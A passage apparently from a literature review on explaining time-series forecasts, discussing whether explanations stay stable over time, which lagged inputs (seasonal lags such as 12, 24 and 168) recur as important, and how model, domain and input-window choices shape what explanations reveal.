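There is little evidence that explanations of forecasts hold over time. Only *CredWise* reports a similarity score for explanations from different periods, and it does not forecast a time series. No study in the table refits a forecaster and then explains the old and new versions on the same windows.

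Some findings about the inputs recur across studies. Recent values matter in forecasts of share prices and airline passengers. Seasonal lags rank high where the series has a strong seasonal pattern and the model can use it. Both studies of airline passengers found lag 12 important, and the pedestrian model relied on lags 24 and 168. These results come from different models and explainers, which makes them more convincing than any one ranking.

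These findings also depend on which inputs the models received. Widener and colleagues chose lags to suit each domain before training the boosted-tree model, so the explanation could only rank lags they already thought useful. If Omura's 24 values are 15 minutes apart, they cover six hours and cannot include the same time on the previous day. When the input window or the table leaves out a seasonal lag, its absence from the explanation means little.

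How much forecasts depend on recent rather than older values varies across models and domains. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent preference for recent values across three kinds of forecaster on three datasets. Hertel and colleagues' two load forecasters relied on different inputs, although they were about equally accurate. The most useful input for forecasting car-part sales was whether there were any sales in the previous month, while for power use it was the value half an hour earlier. An analyst who changes the model or the domain should therefore expect to explain the forecasts again, even if accuracy stays the same.
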